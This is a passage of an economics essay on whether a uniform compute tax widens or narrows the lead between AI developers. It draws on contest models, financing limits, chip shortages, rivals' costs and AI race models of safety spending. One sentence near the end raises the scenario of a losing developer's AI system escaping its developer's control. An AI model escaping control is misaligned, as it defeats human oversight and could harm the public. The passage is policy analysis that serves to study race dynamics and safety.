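In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) objected that real caps are often not rigid. An Israeli party that exceeded its campaign limit in 1999 paid a fine, and American baseball teams that exceed the league's salary limit pay a "luxury tax" on the excess. Kaplan and Wettstein therefore modelled a cap as an increase in the cost of bidding that applies equally to both sides. They found that the bids themselves fall, but each side's average spending and chance of winning stay exactly the same.

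A uniform compute tax is a simple case of such an increase. In the example without a cap, the leader still spends 5 on average and the laggard 2 after a 20 per cent tax, but they now get only 4.17 and 1.67 units of compute. The odds remain 80 to 20, and the developers' profits don't change. Compute suppliers receive less, by the amount the government collects. Kaplan and Wettstein similarly conclude that the losers are those who receive the bids.

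*Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (Che and Gale, 2006) gives an intuitive explanation for this neutrality. It treats each lobbyist as choosing how much cost to bear instead of what to bid. If both face the same cost for any given bid, whoever bears the higher cost still makes the higher bid, so the relationship between costs and bids doesn't matter. In an all-pay auction this is true even if the extra charge rises steeply with the size of the bid, because only the order of the bids counts. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, a charge that raised the price of the leader's compute by a larger percentage than the laggard's would change their relative compute, and therefore their chances of winning.

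A uniform tax can favour the leader if it comes on top of a hard limit on compute. Suppose a regulator limits each developer in the all-pay example to 4.5 units. At a price of 1, both buy 4.5 units and the odds are even. A 20 per cent tax raises the cost of reaching the limit to 5.40, but an even chance at a prize of 10 is worth only 5 to the laggard. The laggard now often buys nothing, and the odds return to 80 to 20 in the leader's favour.

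A hard limit on money doesn't interact with the tax in this way. If both developers had budgets of 4.5, they would spend everything and have even chances before and after the tax. All-pay auctions in which only one developer is short of money are harder to analyse because budget constraints can leave them without an equilibrium, as Liu, Qin and Wang (2025) show in *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints*. One difficulty is that a rich leader wants to bid just above the laggard's entire budget, and there is no smallest amount above it. The Tullock contest avoids this problem because a tiny advantage in compute barely changes the odds.

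### When rivals have different costs

Che and Gale's reply also covers lobbyists with different costs, for example because one is better at raising money. A fine for exceeding the cap still does not change who wins or the total cost the lobbyists bear. The better fundraiser can pay both the bid and the fine more easily, so its relative advantage is unchanged. A non-monetary penalty, such as prison, adds the same burden to both sides. That burden is proportionally larger for the side with lower costs, so it narrows the gap and intensifies the competition.

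By the same arithmetic, a percentage tax on compute has a different effect from a fixed charge per unit when developers pay different prices. Suppose the leader in the Tullock example has negotiated a price of 0.80, while the laggard pays 1. The leader then buys 4.59 units for every unit the laggard buys. A 20 per cent tax raises their prices to 0.96 and 1.20, and the ratio stays at 4.59. A charge of 0.20 per unit raises them to 1.00 and 1.20, and the ratio falls slightly to 4.48.

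Developers can also replace some compute with researchers. In Kaplan and Wettstein's model, a bid can combine money with effort, and neutrality holds as long as both sides can trade one for the other on the same terms. Che and Gale show that neutrality can fail if the stronger side relies more on money, because a limit on money then hurts that side more. By the same reasoning, a compute tax would weaken a leader that relied more on compute than its rival did.

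### Ratios and differences

The Tullock contest depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a contest that depends on the difference between them. In the difference version, the leader's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + e^(k(Y − X)))

Here k determines how much each unit of advantage counts. Having 4 units against 1 gives the same odds as 103 against 100, whereas in a Tullock contest the second advantage would barely improve the odds. A developer that buys nothing also keeps some chance of winning, while in a Tullock contest it would have none.

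Proportional cuts change the odds here because they shrink the difference in compute. Setting k to about 0.46 makes the two versions comparable, since 3 extra units then give an 80 per cent chance of winning. With a prize of 13.5, the leader buys 4 units and the laggard buys 1. After the 20 per cent tax, the laggard buys 0.83 units, assuming it values the prize enough to keep spending its whole budget, and the leader buys 3.11. The leader's advantage falls from 3 units to 2.27, the compute ratio falls from 4 to 3.73, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 80 to 74 per cent.

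In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side commits 65.8 units of effort. The second commits none but still has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning. If a tax made effort 20 per cent more expensive, the first side would cut its effort to 60.5 units and its chance of winning would fall from 93.3 to 91.8 per cent. The tax would therefore hurt the stronger side, even though the weaker side commits no effort and so pays no tax.

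It is not obvious which version suits AI development. Hirshleifer expected ratios to fit battles fought under nearly ideal conditions, and differences to fit battles where the loser has somewhere to hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both versions from general axioms, so neither is just a convenient formula. Jia and colleagues describe another way to derive them, based on how luck enters the contest. Luck that multiplies the effect of effort can produce the ratio version, and luck that adds to it can produce the difference version. A lucky discovery that makes every chip twice as productive multiplies the effect of effort, which favours the ratio version.

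It also matters whether the difference is measured in compute or in capability. Jia and colleagues point out that the ratio and difference versions are mathematically the same except for a logarithm. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's capability, and the odds depend on the difference in capability. Equal percentage cuts in compute then leave that difference unchanged, so the odds depend on the ratio of compute. They also depend on that ratio if each developer's chance is its share of total performance, as in Jensen and colleagues' model, and performance is a power of compute. Neutrality is therefore less of a special case than Hirshleifer's comparison might suggest.

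Jia and colleagues also discuss contests that may have no winner, like a race to a technology that may be unattainable. One formula for the leader's chance of winning is X/(s + X + Y), where s is a positive constant. With s equal to 1 and a prize of 18, the leader again buys 4 units and the laggard 1, and the chance that neither succeeds is 17 per cent. The tax raises that chance to 19 per cent. It also raises the compute ratio slightly, to 4.09, because the leader is competing partly against the difficulty of the task, and the tax weakens the laggard but does not make the task easier.

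### Measuring the lead in months

The size of a lead can also mean the time between two developers reaching the same capability. This may be the most relevant measure for a leader deciding whether it has time to delay a model for safety tests.

A tax that slows everyone by the same proportion lengthens the lead in months. If the leader is 10 months from some goal and the laggard is 20, the lead is 10 months. If the tax makes everything take 10 per cent longer, they arrive after 11 and 22 months, and the lead grows to 11 months.

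The effect is smaller if compute keeps growing, as in Gan's model, where it doubles every six months. Suppose two developers start at the same capability, and the leader has four times the laggard's compute and needs 18 months to finish. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the laggard needs 26.6 months. If the tax reduces both developers' compute by a sixth throughout, the leader needs 19.0 months and the laggard 27.9, so the lead grows from 8.6 months to 8.8.

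The same tax therefore has different effects on different measures of the lead:

| Measure of the lead | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Difference in compute | 3.00 units | 2.50 units |
| Difference in performance, if performance is the square root of compute | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Months between arrival dates | 8.6 | 8.8 |

In Gan's contest, the odds of winning the commercial prize depend on the difference between developers' arrival dates. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If these two developers were the only contestants, the longer lead would raise the leader's chance of winning only slightly, from 65.6 to 66.0 per cent.

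A policy that slowed the growth of compute, instead of reducing its level once, could have a larger effect. When compute doubles every six months, a laggard with a quarter of the leader's compute needs 12 months to reach the leader's current amount. If doubling took seven months, the laggard would need 14 months, even though the leader still had four times as much compute. A tax at a constant rate doesn't by itself slow growth, but a rate that rose every year could.

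## Financing and chip supply: what makes the burden unequal

In the Tullock contest, a uniform tax leaves the compute ratio at 4 if the laggard's budget stays the same and both developers face the same percentage rise in price. In practice, investors may cut the laggard's budget, and tax rules or chip sellers may raise the price more for one developer than for the other.

### When investors cut the laggard's budget

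A developer that is short of cash often cannot borrow all it needs, because lenders cannot reliably check what its next model will do or what customers will pay for it. Lenders also have little to sell if the company fails, because the researchers leave, the models lose value as better ones appear, and any rented chips belong to the cloud company.

Investors would limit their funding even if they could judge a company's prospects perfectly. One reason is that owners who have promised most of their gains to investors have less reason to work hard, which Hoffmann, Inderst and Moslener (2017) model in *Taxing externalities under financing constraints*. A worked example in their 2013 draft uses a project that pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. By their formulas, owners who promise investors 5 work hard enough to succeed half the time, so investors can expect 2.5. If the owners promise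 6, the chance of success drops to 40 per cent and investors can expect only 2.4. The owners therefore cannot raise more than 2.5, whatever they promise.

The most the firm can raise is proportional to the square of the payoff from success. If that payoff were 9 instead of 10, the limit would fall by 19 per cent, to about 2.03.

In the contest, a tax alone gives investors no reason to cut the laggard's budget, because the same money still buys the same chance of winning. They might cut it if they expected customers to buy less AI at higher prices, or if the tax made them more cautious. If they cut it from 1 to 0.8 and the prize is still worth 25, the leader's best response is to spend √(25 × 0.8) − 0.8, or 3.67, instead of 4. Even though it spends less, the leader goes from having 4 times the laggard's compute to about 4.6 times, and its chance of winning rises from 80 to 82 per cent. The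 laggard loses more in investment (0.20) than it pays in tax (0.13).

A budget cut can also reverse the result from price theory. If the leader's elasticity is 2, the ratio falls to 3.33 when the laggard's budget stays at 1, but rises to 4.17 when the budget drops to 0.8.

If the tax shrinks the prize, the leader also has less to compete for. The ratio of the leader's spending to the laggard's is √(V/B) − 1, where V is the prize and B is the laggard's budget, so it rises only if B falls by a larger percentage than V. The example from Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that B would fall by more, at least for a laggard that has already raised all it can. If the prize and the payoff to the laggard's investors both fall by 10 per cent, the laggard's budget falls by 19 per cent and the ratio rises from 4 to 4.27. But if the leader also depends on investors, and they cut both budgets by the same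 percentage, the ratio does not change.

Investors can become cautious even without a tax. In October 2026, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company and large Nvidia customer, fell sharply as doubts grew about the returns on AI investment and its long-term financing, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

### Leaving the race

Training a competitive model may require some minimum amount of compute. If that minimum is 0.9 units, a laggard with a budget of 1 can compete before the tax but not after it, because the tax reduces the compute it can afford to 0.83 units.

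Borrowing limits can have the same effect. In the example from Hoffmann and colleagues, investors will provide at most 2.5, so a firm can finance a project that needs 2.3. If all of that money is for compute, a 20 per cent tax increases the amount needed to 2.76, which the firm can't borrow at any interest rate.

When one of several laggards leaves, the others may gain. Suppose the leader faces two laggards with budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, and each developer needs at least 0.35 units to compete. Before the tax, the leader spends 4 and wins 80 per cent of the time. The tax reduces the poorer laggard to 0.33 units, so it drops out. The leader then spends 3.27 and wins 85 per cent of the time, while the remaining laggard's chance rises from 12 to 15 per cent. The ratio of the leader's compute to the remaining laggard's falls from 6.7 to 5.5, even though the leader is now more likely to win.

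If the only laggard leaves, the leader in the contest model would buy almost no compute, because any amount would win. Real companies also need compute to serve customers and improve their products, so a real leader would cut its purchases less. But it would still have less reason to hurry once its last close rival had left.

### Setting the rate when firms depend on outside finance

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly ask what rate a government should set for a pollution tax when firms need outside money. In their model, firms start with nothing and must raise enough to pay for production, cleaner technology and the tax. The government doesn't know how much it would cost each firm to pollute less, and it returns the tax revenue to firms in equal shares.

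The best single tax rate equals the Pigouvian rate if outside finance has no extra cost, and is lower if it does. First, firms have to raise more money to pay for cleaner technology, which weakens their owners' incentive to work hard. Second, the tax shifts money from firms that find it expensive to reduce pollution to firms that find it cheap. The firms with higher costs already need more outside finance, so their output falls by more than the other firms' output rises.

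The first effect is larger the closer firms are to their borrowing limit, because the cost of raising more grows without bound as a firm approaches that limit. In the worked example, a firm that has raised 1.39 out of a possible 2.5 gives up 1.25 for each additional 1 it raises, counting both repayments and the effect of weaker effort. If every firm were in this position and each unit of pollution did harm worth 0.20, the first effect alone would lower the best tax to 0.16.

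Later work on the same problem reaches similar conclusions. Heider and Inderst's *A Corporate Finance Perspective on Environmental Policy* (2022) studies a cap on emissions with tradable permits. The cap affects both how much each firm pollutes and how many firms there are. When an industry as a whole is short of funds, the best cap is looser than the Pigouvian one. Döttling and Rola-Janicka's *How to design carbon pricing under financial constraints* concludes more generally from the earlier research that the best emissions tax usually differs from the standard Pigouvian rate.

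These results apply only partly to AI. In the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, firms don't compete, so weaker effort is only a loss. If AI developers are racing too fast, somewhat less effort could benefit everyone else, which would be a reason not to lower the rate.

The tax's effect also depends on how the government uses the revenue, which the running example assumes helps neither developer. If the government instead returned it in equal shares in time for developers to spend it, each would receive about 0.51. The laggard could then buy 1.26 units, more than before the tax, while the leader would buy 3.86. The compute ratio would fall to 3.1, but the two together would buy slightly more compute than they did without a tax, which would defeat the purpose if the government wanted to slow development.

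Hoffmann and colleagues also recommend grants that grow with the size of a firm's loan. Firms that need little outside money have no reason to borrow more just to collect a larger grant, because unnecessary borrowing is costly for them too. They cite the subsidised loans that KfW, a German state-owned bank, offers to firms that save energy. A similar scheme for compute would favour developers that depend more on loans.

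### Existing chips, untaxed inputs and tax deductions

A tax on new purchases exempts the chips that developers already own. This helps a budget-constrained developer however few chips it owns.

An unconstrained leader gains from the exemption only if it already owns more chips than it wants after the tax, which is 3.33 units in the contest. If it owns 3, it buys 0.33 more and ends up where it would have been without the exemption. If it owns 4, it has no reason to switch any off, so it keeps all 4, and the ratio against a laggard that owns none rises to 4.8.

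The advantage of already owning chips shrinks as developers add new ones. If each developer's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the chips it owned at the start make up half of its total after six months and a quarter after a year. Advance notice of the tax could make the exemption for owned chips more valuable, because developers with spare cash could stock up before the tax took effect, which budget-constrained developers could not do. A tax on the use of compute would remove both the advantage of already owning chips and the incentive to stock up.

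Developers also differ in how much of their spending the tax covers. If compute is 60 per cent of the leader's costs and 40 per cent of the laggard's, a 20 per cent tax raises the leader's costs by 12 per cent and the laggard's by 8 per cent. If each needs compute and staff in fixed proportions, the ratio of the leader's total effort to the laggard's falls from 4 to 3.91. If compute is instead 40 per cent of the leader's costs and 60 per cent of the laggard's, the ratio rises to 4.09.

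The definition of taxable compute can create similar differences. Faivre and Cen name AI developers, companies that deploy AI and data-centre owners as possible taxpayers for a levy on data centres. Suppose each unit of compute costs 1, of which 0.60 pays for chips and 0.40 for electricity, buildings and other expenses. If a 20% tax applies only to the chips when a developer buys them but to the full price when a developer rents, the owner's cost rises to 1.12 and the renter's to 1.20. If the leader owns its chips and the laggard rents, the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's rises to 4.18. A tax only on chip sales would treat them equally if cloud companies passed it on in full.

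Businesses can normally deduct their costs, including many taxes, from their taxable profits. At the American federal rate of 21 per cent, a profitable leader that pays 0.67 in compute tax saves 0.14 in income tax that year. This doesn't change how much compute it wants, because the income tax takes the same 21 per cent of what the compute earns. A loss-making laggard has no income tax to reduce, so it must carry the deduction forward until it makes a profit, if it ever does.

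The delay matters to the laggard because it needs the cash now. If it could recover 21 per cent of the compute tax at once, it could afford 0.86 units instead of 0.83. That difference is small compared with the effect of losing a fifth of its budget.

### Who pays when chips are scarce

Under full pass-through, a 20 per cent tax raises the price of compute from 1 to 1.20. But suppose manufacturers have made 5 units, cannot make more for some time, and have set the price at 1 because developers want exactly 5 units at that price. At 1.20, the two developers in the contest would buy only 4.17 units between them. To sell the rest, sellers would have to cut the price until developers again paid 1 including tax. Sellers would then keep 0.83 per unit, and one developer would still buy 4 units and the other 1.

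Usually supply responds to price a little. For small taxes, economists calculate pass-through as:

pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price they receive rises by 1 per cent. Pass-through is about 10 per cent if the supply elasticity is 0.2, the leader's demand elasticity is 2 and the laggard is budget-constrained. The price developers pay then rises by only 2 per cent, and the compute ratio falls to about 3.9, instead of 3.33 under full pass-through.

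In 2026 several parts of the chip supply chain were short of capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, could not meet demand in June, according to its chief executive, C.C. Wei (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October Wei said the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Chen expected long shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors (2026, *AI hands foundries pricing power*). SK hynix, a leading maker of this memory, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

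Sellers could afford to absorb a tax. Their margins for the third calendar quarter, or Nvidia's nearest equivalent, were:

| Company | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 74.8% | 67% |
| TSMC | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| SK hynix | not given | 80% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, and operating margin is the share left after research and other running costs are also deducted. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so it spends about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue on production. If it absorbed a 20 per cent tax, it would keep about 83 cents of each dollar buyers paid, which is still more than three times its production costs.

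Sellers with high margins may still pass on the tax, however. A seller with spare capacity and little competition may set its price at a fixed multiple of its costs, and would then pass on a percentage tax in full. The shortage of capacity, rather than high margins, would stop sellers from passing on the tax, but only if they had already raised prices as far as the market would bear.

Wei's remarks suggest that TSMC has not done this. If customers want more chips at the current price than are available, the price is below the level that would balance supply and demand. Sellers may hold it down to keep the goodwill of long-term customers. In that case, they could add the tax to the price and still sell every chip.

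This would favour a developer with money to spare. Suppose the leader wanted more than 4 units at a price of 1 but could not get them, and still wants more at 1.20. The laggard can now afford only 0.83 units, which frees 0.17. If the leader buys that 0.17, it has 4.17 units and the ratio rises to 5. The same shortage can therefore leave the ratio unchanged or raise it a good deal, depending on how sellers set prices. Cloud prices rose in the summer of 2026, which suggests that prices for rented compute, at least, were moving towards the level that balances supply and demand.

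Long-term contracts also affect who pays the tax. The buyer pays it if the contract fixes the price before tax, regardless of market conditions, and the seller pays it if the fixed price includes tax. Nam reports that such contracts cover more than half of SK hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's most advanced production and packaging. If a compute tax made AI chips less profitable, TSMC could give more of this capacity to phone chips, which would reduce the supply of AI chips and raise their price. TSMC has limited scope to do this, because phones bring in 21 per cent of its revenue and high-performance computing 68 per cent, by 郑's figures. If only one country imposed the tax, selling the AI chips elsewhere would be a much easier alternative.

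Pass-through would probably rise over time. Manufacturers can do little to change supply until new plants open. TSMC's second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another plant in Tainan, for 3-nanometre chips, in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). After such plants open, lower revenue per chip could lead manufacturers to build less, which would make compute scarcer and more expensive than without the tax. Supply is already growing quickly. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75 per cent in the fiscal year ending January 2028, although some of that growth may come from higher prices.

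### Making chips or renting them from a rival

Google designs its own AI chips, so it is partly its own supplier. If sellers absorb the tax, a developer that buys from Nvidia pays nothing extra, while a company like Google pays the tax on its own chips out of its profits. If supply were fixed and the tax covered its own use, it would still have no reason to use fewer chips, because it would owe the same tax if it rented them to others.

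An exemption for a company's own use would change this. Suppose the leader makes its own chips, the laggard rents from it, and the total supply is 5 units. The tax reduces what the leader earns from renting out a chip but doesn't apply to chips it uses itself, so it keeps more of them. If each developer still spends the same amount on compute, counting the rent the leader forgoes as spending, the leader ends up with 4.14 units and the laggard with 0.86. The ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's rises from 4 to 4.8.

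Even without an exemption, a tax authority has to value the chips a company makes for its own use, which have no sale price. If it valued them at production cost, and that cost was half the market price, a 20 per cent tax would come to only 10 per cent of the market price. A fixed charge per unit of compute avoids this problem.

Companies that design their own chips are still exposed to shortages. Chen reports that Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, has obtained more of TSMC's capacity as it expands its work on AI chips. Annapurna competes with Nvidia for the same production lines.

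A developer that rents compute from a rival also risks that the rival may charge it more to weaken it as a competitor. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) calls this a vertical price squeeze. The company loses some profit as a supplier but gains more as a competitor.

A tax could make it profitable for a cloud company to withhold compute from a rival AI developer when it wasn't before. Suppose the company spends 0.70 to provide a unit of compute and rents it to the rival for 1. It makes 0.30, while withholding the unit would raise the profits of its own AI business by 0.20, so it rents the unit out. If it has to absorb the tax, it receives 0.83 and makes only 0.13, so withholding the unit becomes more profitable. This assumes that no one else would rent the unit. In a shortage, the cloud company could replace the rival with another customer at little cost, with or without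 a tax, and the rival's best protection would be a long contract.

### Why a leader might welcome the tax

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors enough. Salop and Scheffman call this strategy raising rivals' costs, and they include lobbying for costly regulations among its methods. They contrast it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive rivals out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs requires no such losses and can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market.

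Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. A rule that raises costs leads the rivals to produce less, which pushes up the price. The dominant firm gains if, at its original level of output, the price rises by more than its average cost. This happens if the rise in its average cost is less than the following fraction of the rise in its rivals' marginal cost:

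1 / (1 + η / ((1 − m)·f))

Here η is the price elasticity of customers' demand, m is the dominant firm's market share, and f is the elasticity of its rivals' supply. Suppose η is 0.5 and f is 2. For a leader with half the market, the fraction is two-thirds. If the leader needs half as much compute as its rivals to serve each customer, a uniform tax raises its cost per customer by half as much as theirs. Half is less than two-thirds, so the leader gains. With 80 per cent of the market, the fraction is only 0.44, and the same tax would reduce the leader's profits because its rivals are too small for their cutbacks to raise the price much.

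Salop and Scheffman also cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of the Pennington case, in which an industry-wide wage contract in American coal mining raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large, more mechanised ones. A uniform compute tax would likewise favour developers that needed less compute per sale.

A rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase an industry's profits if new firms can't easily enter, demand is inelastic, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. A tax that exempts existing chips could meet the last condition, because companies would pay it only on additional chips. The tax on those chips would push up the price of AI services.

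A leader competing for a prize has another reason to support the tax. In the Tullock contest, the leader's expected profit is (√V − √B)², which is 16 before the tax. If the tax leads investors to cut the laggard's budget from 1 to 0.8, the leader's profit rises to 16.86, even after paying its own tax. The leader would therefore be willing to spend up to 0.86 on lobbying for the tax.

The leader's gain disappears if the tax also reduces the value of the prize by more than about 4 per cent. Its profit then falls below 16, even though it may be further ahead of the laggard. A leader could therefore oppose a tax that would widen its lead.

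### Which developer each mechanism favours

| Mechanism | Developer favoured | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Investors cut the laggard's budget | Leader | The budget falls by a larger percentage than the prize |
| A laggard leaves the race | Leader and any remaining laggards | The laggard can no longer afford the minimum amount of compute |
| Government returns the revenue in equal shares | Laggard | The laggard is budget-constrained and receives the money in time to spend it |
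| Existing chips are exempt | Developer that owns chips | It is budget-constrained, or owns more than it would want at the new price |
| Some inputs are untaxed | Developer that spends a smaller share on taxed compute | The developers can't easily change their mix of inputs |
| The laggard has to wait for its tax deduction | Leader | The leader is profitable, and the laggard is making a loss and is short of cash |
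| Chip supply is fixed and sellers absorb the tax | Neither | Prices already balance supply and demand, and the tax covers companies' own chips |
| Chip supply is fixed and sellers pass on the tax | Developer with money to spare | Prices were too low to balance supply and demand |
| A company's use of its own chips is untaxed | Developer that makes its own chips | Its rival buys or rents taxed compute |
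| A cloud company withholds compute from a rival | The cloud company's own AI business | The cloud company absorbs the tax and has no other customer for the chips |

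## Models of AI races: whether a larger lead brings more caution

A developer with a larger lead may take more care, in which case a tax that favoured the leader could make development safer. In several models of AI races, developers choose how careful to be or how fast to go. None of these models includes a uniform tax on developers with unequal budgets, so any conclusions about such a tax have to be inferred from them.

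### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds AI first and then avoids disaster with probability s. Choosing complete safety therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability.

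A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the top team leads the second by a capability gap of Δ. If the top team chooses safety s, the second can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses:

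s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to it. If the gap shrank to 0.24, the leader's safety would fall to 0.4 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

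By inference, a tax that reduced the capability gap by a fifth would also reduce the leader's safety by a fifth, unless the gap was already larger than the enmity. Only the gap between the top two teams matters, so the leader would be no more careful if the tax drove out the third-placed team. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, but they draw every team's capability at random, so an extra team may be a close rival to the leader.

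Lower enmity makes the leader more cautious, as a larger capability gap does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every firm pledges half, and considers the donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls by three-eighths. In the example above, that raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Without the pledges, the capability gap would have to grow from 0.3 to 0.48 to raise safety as much.

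Armstrong and colleagues also find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut in safety would put it in front, unless the leader also cuts its safety, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning from such a cut. A compute tax could add to this problem, because the government would need to know how much compute each developer uses, and publishing those figures would reveal something about the developers' capabilities.

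### Making compute more expensive for everyone

The teams in that model don't buy anything, so it cannot show how they would respond to a price. Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy compute at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that uses Xₚ units for performance and Xₛ units for safety gets:

performance: p = B·Xₚ^β

odds of safety: s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ

Odds of 19 to 1, for example, mean a 95 per cent chance of being safe. A and B measure how productive the developer's compute is in each use, and α and β determine how quickly extra compute loses its effect. The safety–performance tradeoff, θ, is positive when a more capable system needs more safety compute to remain equally safe, and negative when better performance makes safety easier.

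A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1, a disaster costs each developer d, and σ is the probability that there is no disaster. If any developer can cause a disaster, each one maximises:

σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xₛ + Xₚ)

These equations have no convenient general solution, so Jensen and colleagues use a computer program. It starts with a guess, works out each developer's best response to the others, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They check each claim over many combinations of parameters and call the results robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

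The paper's first claim is that when identical developers face the same price, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, it makes a safe outcome less likely or has no effect. The paper's introduction appears to state this condition the wrong way round, but the derivation supports the claim as given here.

If a developer halves both kinds of compute, the cut in safety compute lowers the odds of safety, but the cut in performance compute raises them because a weaker system is easier to keep safe. The odds rise overall when θ is greater than α/β. This threshold is 1 if safety and performance both rise with the square root of compute.

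A moderate tax has only a small effect in this model. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, each of two developers would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being safe before the tax. Without the tax, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 9.8 per cent. By the paper's equations, a 20 per cent tax lowers that chance to about 9.6 per cent if θ is 1.5 and raises it to about 10.0 per cent if θ is 0.5.

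Nobody has measured θ well. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but that work varied model size, not the compute used for safety.

### Helping one developer more than another

A uniform tax can also change the developers' relative positions. If it cuts the laggard's compute by a larger percentage than the leader's, it has some of the same effects as a discount for the leader. Two other claims by Jensen and colleagues are about such discounts.

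According to Claim 2, a large enough discount for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, provided that the developers would lose something in a disaster. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the favoured one can put its discounted compute into safety. But a smaller discount can make disaster more likely, because the favoured developer uses some of it to build a more capable and therefore more dangerous system. A small advantage can also be especially bad for safety, according to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, since the laggard may try to catch up by cutting corners on safety. If developers valued performance for its own sake, instead of competing for a fixed prize, even one with no serious rivals would have a reason to keep improving its system.

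A 20 per cent tax is unlikely to create the enormous advantage that Claim 2 requires. Claim 3 is more relevant because it concerns moderate discounts. In Claim 3, one developer is more productive than the other, and a subsidy halves the price of compute for one of them. In the paper's illustration, the more productive developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute.

If any developer can cause a disaster, which one it is safer to help depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to spend on safety. Helping the more productive one pressures the other to cut corners, so it is safer to help the less productive one. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and it is safer to help the more productive one because this relieves some of the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ in the paper's illustration, it is safest to help neither.

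If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is greater than −1, which includes every case in which performance makes safety harder. The laggard may still cut corners, but this is dangerous only if it wins, and its rival's discount makes it less likely to win. Whether a wider lead is better therefore depends partly on whether a losing developer's system could do serious harm, for example by escaping the developer's control before the race ends.

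A leader is also not necessarily more careful than a laggard. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer badly underestimates how hard safety is, helping its rival is better. But if the developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, helping the less worried one is often safer, because it might sacrifice much more safety to keep up than the more worried one would.

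### Adding budgets to the model

Developers in this model can buy as much compute as they like at the going price, and none can enter or leave the race, so the model cannot show what happens when a laggard runs out of cash or drops out. No published model appears to combine a uniform tax, unequal budgets and a choice of safety level. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes close to including budgets, since its firms divide resources between speed and safety.

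A budget is easy to add to Jensen and colleagues' equations, however. Let Mₛ and Mₚ be the money a developer spends on each use, so that it buys Mₛ/r and Mₚ/r units. If β is the same for everyone, the price cancels out of the chance of winning, as it does in the Tullock contest. The odds of safety become:

s = A·r^(θβ − α)·Mₛ^α / (B^θ·Mₚ^(θβ))

If α, β and θ are the same for every developer, a uniform tax therefore has the same effect as a change in A, the productivity of safety compute. This holds whatever the developers' budgets are, as long as the tax changes neither the budgets nor the prize. If θ equals α/β, the tax changes neither the odds of winning nor the chance of disaster, even if one developer's budget is four times the other's. If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a 20 per cent tax has the same effect as a 4.7 per cent increase in the productivity of everyone's safety compute.

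The developers may then divide their money differently between safety and performance, which could change the lead a little. In this version of the model, though, the laggard's lack of cash doesn't change how the tax affects safety.

In his summary, Jensen is unenthusiastic about using price changes to improve safety. He suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because it rewards safety directly.

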